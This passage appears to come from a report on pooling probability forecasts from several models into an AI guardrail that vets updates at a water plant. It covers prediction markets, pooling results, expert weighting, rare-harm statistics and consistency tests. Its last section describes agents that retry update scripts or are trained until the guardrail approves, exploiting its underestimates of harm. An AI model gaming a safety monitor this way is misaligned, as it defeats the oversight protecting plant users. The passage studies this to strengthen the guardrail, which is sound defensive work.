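A trader *exploits* the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A *logical inductor* is a market that no trader can exploit using a strategy whose computing time grows only polynomially with the number of days. Traders' orders must also change continuously with prices, because otherwise there might be no stable price for a claim such as "this claim's price is below 0.50".

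Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can produce such a market for any set of axioms a computer can list. Its prices converge, since a trader could otherwise profit forever by buying low and selling high, and in the limit they are coherent. The prices also reflect patterns before anything is proved, such as a probability of about 10 percent that a distant digit of pi is a 7. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm impractical because it uses computing power inefficiently and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. The algorithm shows that partial reasoners can in principle correct one another, but no one could use it to vet an update due tomorrow.

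Simpler markets have been run in practice. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), AI agents with £1,000 each take turns trading on a yes-or-no question. An automatic market maker sets the price by a formula based on the logarithmic score. A trader who cares only about the expected profit from the current round does best by moving the price to their own probability. Neyman and Roughgarden point out that if traders learn nothing from one another, the final price is just the last trader's opinion. If three plant models with fixed estimates traded this way, the final price would be the estimate of whichever model traded last.

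### Which pools forecast best

Results from tournaments for human forecasters tend to favor geometric pooling. The evidence includes Satopää and colleagues' geopolitical questions and a 2021 analysis by Jaime Sevilla, cited by Neyman and Roughgarden, of 899 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. When Sevilla weighted recent forecasts more heavily, averaging the log-odds gave a Brier score of 0.116, compared with 0.122 for averaging the probabilities. Extremizing the average log-odds lowered the score to 0.111.

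Pools of language models can forecast about as well as crowds of people. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues put 31 questions from a Metaculus tournament to 12 language models and took the median answer. Its Brier score was 0.20, against 0.19 for a crowd of 925 people and 0.25 for always answering 50 percent. The models' forecasts averaged well above 50 percent, although the outcomes split almost evenly between yes and no. Pooling could not remove that error because the models shared it.

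A forecaster can also improve a pool without being its most accurate member. The *AIA Forecaster* report (Alur and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that combines forecasts from several language-model agents. On questions from busy prediction markets, the system did worse than the market price, but a mixture of the two did better than the price alone.

These results provide little evidence about rare harms. Both answers to the questions were common enough to score, and the advantage of geometric pooling on Metaculus was only 0.006. An average over such questions gives little weight to the case that matters most for a guardrail, where one model detects a danger that the others miss.

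### Weighting experts by test questions

Engineers who assess nuclear plants and other hazards have long had to rely on expert judgment because accidents are too rare to provide enough data. Roger Cooke's *classical model* weights experts by their answers to test questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows but the experts don't. For each quantity, an expert gives a median and a range that should contain the true value 90 percent of the time.

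The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. On ten questions, an expert scores 0.83 if one true answer falls above their range, one falls below it, and four fall inside it on each side of the median. The score drops to 0.10 if two fall above the range, two below it, and three inside it on each side of the median. Cooke weights each expert by this score multiplied by an information score, which rewards narrow ranges, and gives no weight to experts whose calibration score is below a cutoff. He then combines the experts' judgments by linear pooling.

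Abigail Colson and Cooke tested performance weighting in 2017 on 33 professional studies. It beat equal weighting in 32 of them when judged on the same questions that set the weights. They then set the weights using 80 percent of the questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weighting scored higher in 26 studies on a measure combining calibration and information. The gain came from narrower ranges, since equal weighting was better calibrated on the held-out questions.

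That trade is less attractive for a guardrail than for most users, because a range that is too narrow can leave out the dangerous values. The method is still useful at the plant because it can compare models without waiting for an accident. Its weights apply to accidents only if the models that do better on the test questions also predict accidents better, so questions about near misses would be better than questions about average water pressure.

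### When harm is rare

Suppose the owner wants to show that an update causes harm less than once in 1,000 times. If the true rate were 0.001, the chance of n harmless updates in a row would be 0.999ⁿ. To support the claim with 95 percent confidence, this chance must be no more than 0.05:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

The plant therefore needs about 3,000 harmless updates, which would take 58 years at one a week. If one update caused harm, the plant would need about 4,700. The updates must also be independent and resemble the ones to come, so running the same test 3,000 times would not be enough. Murray and colleagues cite the US aviation standard that catastrophic failures must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by counting alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of flying by one aircraft.

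Scores can mislead badly before any harm occurs. Suppose the true rate is 0.001, and one model's estimate is 0.001 while another's is 0.0001. There is a 37 percent chance that 1,000 updates pass without harm, in which case the second model has the better score. Bayes' rule would then multiply its odds relative to the first model by about 2.5. Until harm occurs, any proper score ranks the model with the lowest estimates first, so a guardrail that learns its weights from a record without harm will shift toward models with low estimates.

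Testing the steps that lead to harm takes far less data. If records reliably show a fault rate of 0.10, the owner only has to show that operators miss fewer than 1 in 100 faults. That takes 299 realistic drills without a miss, about a tenth of the number of updates needed to test the harm rate directly. For harms from AI itself, Murray and colleagues note that there is still little data on actual harm to check a risk model against. This makes testing the separate steps more important.

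### Tests to run on the combined estimate

Other tests need no accidents at all, and logical consistency is the easiest to automate. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, put sets of related questions to language models and applied ten checks. One is that the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to one. Another is that P(F) × P(M | F) equals P(F and M). They measured each violation by the profit that a trader could be sure of making from it. For a forecast p that an event happens and q that it doesn't, the profit is

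−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

A model passes if the result is below 0.01. Answers of 0.50 for harm and 0.54 for no harm give 0.002 and pass, while answers of 0.01 and 0.95 give 0.016 and fail, although the sum of each pair differs from 1 by 0.04. The test is more sensitive when the probability of harm is near zero, which suits a guardrail.

Paleka and colleagues tested a range of 2024 models and found that the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate. For some checks, including those on conditional probabilities, the correlation with the Brier score was above 0.9, while other checks were of little use for predicting accuracy. They also built a forecaster that adjusts its answers to remove violations, a form of coherent repair. This improved its results on the checks it was optimized for, but not on other checks, and it did not make the forecasts more accurate. Consistency is therefore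 better as a test than as a training target. Passing the checks is weak evidence of accuracy by itself, since coherent answers can all be wrong.

Calibration needs checking within groups as well as overall. Suppose the guardrail gives every update a harm probability of 0.04, and 4 percent of updates do cause harm. If the harm rate is 1 percent by day and 10 percent at night, with a third of updates at night, the guardrail is calibrated overall but should block the night updates. *Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts* (2019) uses specialists that are active only for members of one group, which gives a performance guarantee for each group even when groups overlap. The same method could cover shifts, vendors and types of controller.

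The combined estimate should also predict harm better than the historical incident rate does. Until it has, a complicated model deserves no more trust than that rate. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) notes that detailed physical weather models do worse than historical averages beyond ten days, even though they run on some of the world's fastest computers.

Removing one model at a time shows how much the decision depends on each. If the guardrail approves an update only because of the vendor's model, someone should check the vendor's evidence before installing the update. If the guardrail blocks an update only because of one model, that model's evidence should be checked too, but the owner shouldn't discard the model just because the others would have allowed the update.

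Adding an exact copy of a model should not change the combined probability, but with equal-weight averaging it does. The plant's reports of 0.02 and 0.20 average 0.11, but with six copies of the lower report the average is 0.046 and the update goes ahead. Yao and colleagues tested for this effect with 15 observations, adding more and more copies of the model with a mean of 4. Bayesian averaging got steadily worse, while stacking stayed the same apart from small numerical errors. Near copies are a harder test, and a more realistic one when several models share code or training data.

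Splitting an event should not change its total probability either. The tester asks for the probability of unsafe water, then for the probabilities of unsafe water through the pumps and by any other route, and checks that the last two add up to the first. Paleka and colleagues include a check like this. It would detect the error in the geometric pool that turned two estimates of 0.20 into 0.098, and it also detects language models whose answers rise when a question lists more ways for something to go wrong.

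### Estimates that agents are selected to pass

A guardrail can pass all these tests on a random sample of actions and still underestimate the harm from the actions it approves. Suppose an agent writes 20 versions of an update script, each with a true harm probability of 0.10. The guardrail's errors are independent, and each version has a 5 percent chance of receiving an estimate below the limit. The chance that at least one version passes is 64 percent, and any version that passes does so because the guardrail underestimated its probability of harm. This can happen without the agent intending it, as long as the agent keeps trying until a version passes.

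Training can have the same effect over a longer period. If developers reward an agent for finishing tasks and the guardrail blocks some of its attempts, training favors habits that get approved. Some of these habits will be safe, and others will exploit cases where the estimated probability of harm is too low. Stronger selection will increase the share of approved actions that exploit these underestimates, unless the guardrail makes few of them.

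The owner should measure calibration on approved actions from the agents in use, and again whenever those agents change. A second estimator that the agents never train against can check a sample of approvals. It also helps to count retries, so that the limit can be stricter for the twentieth version of a rejected script than for the first.
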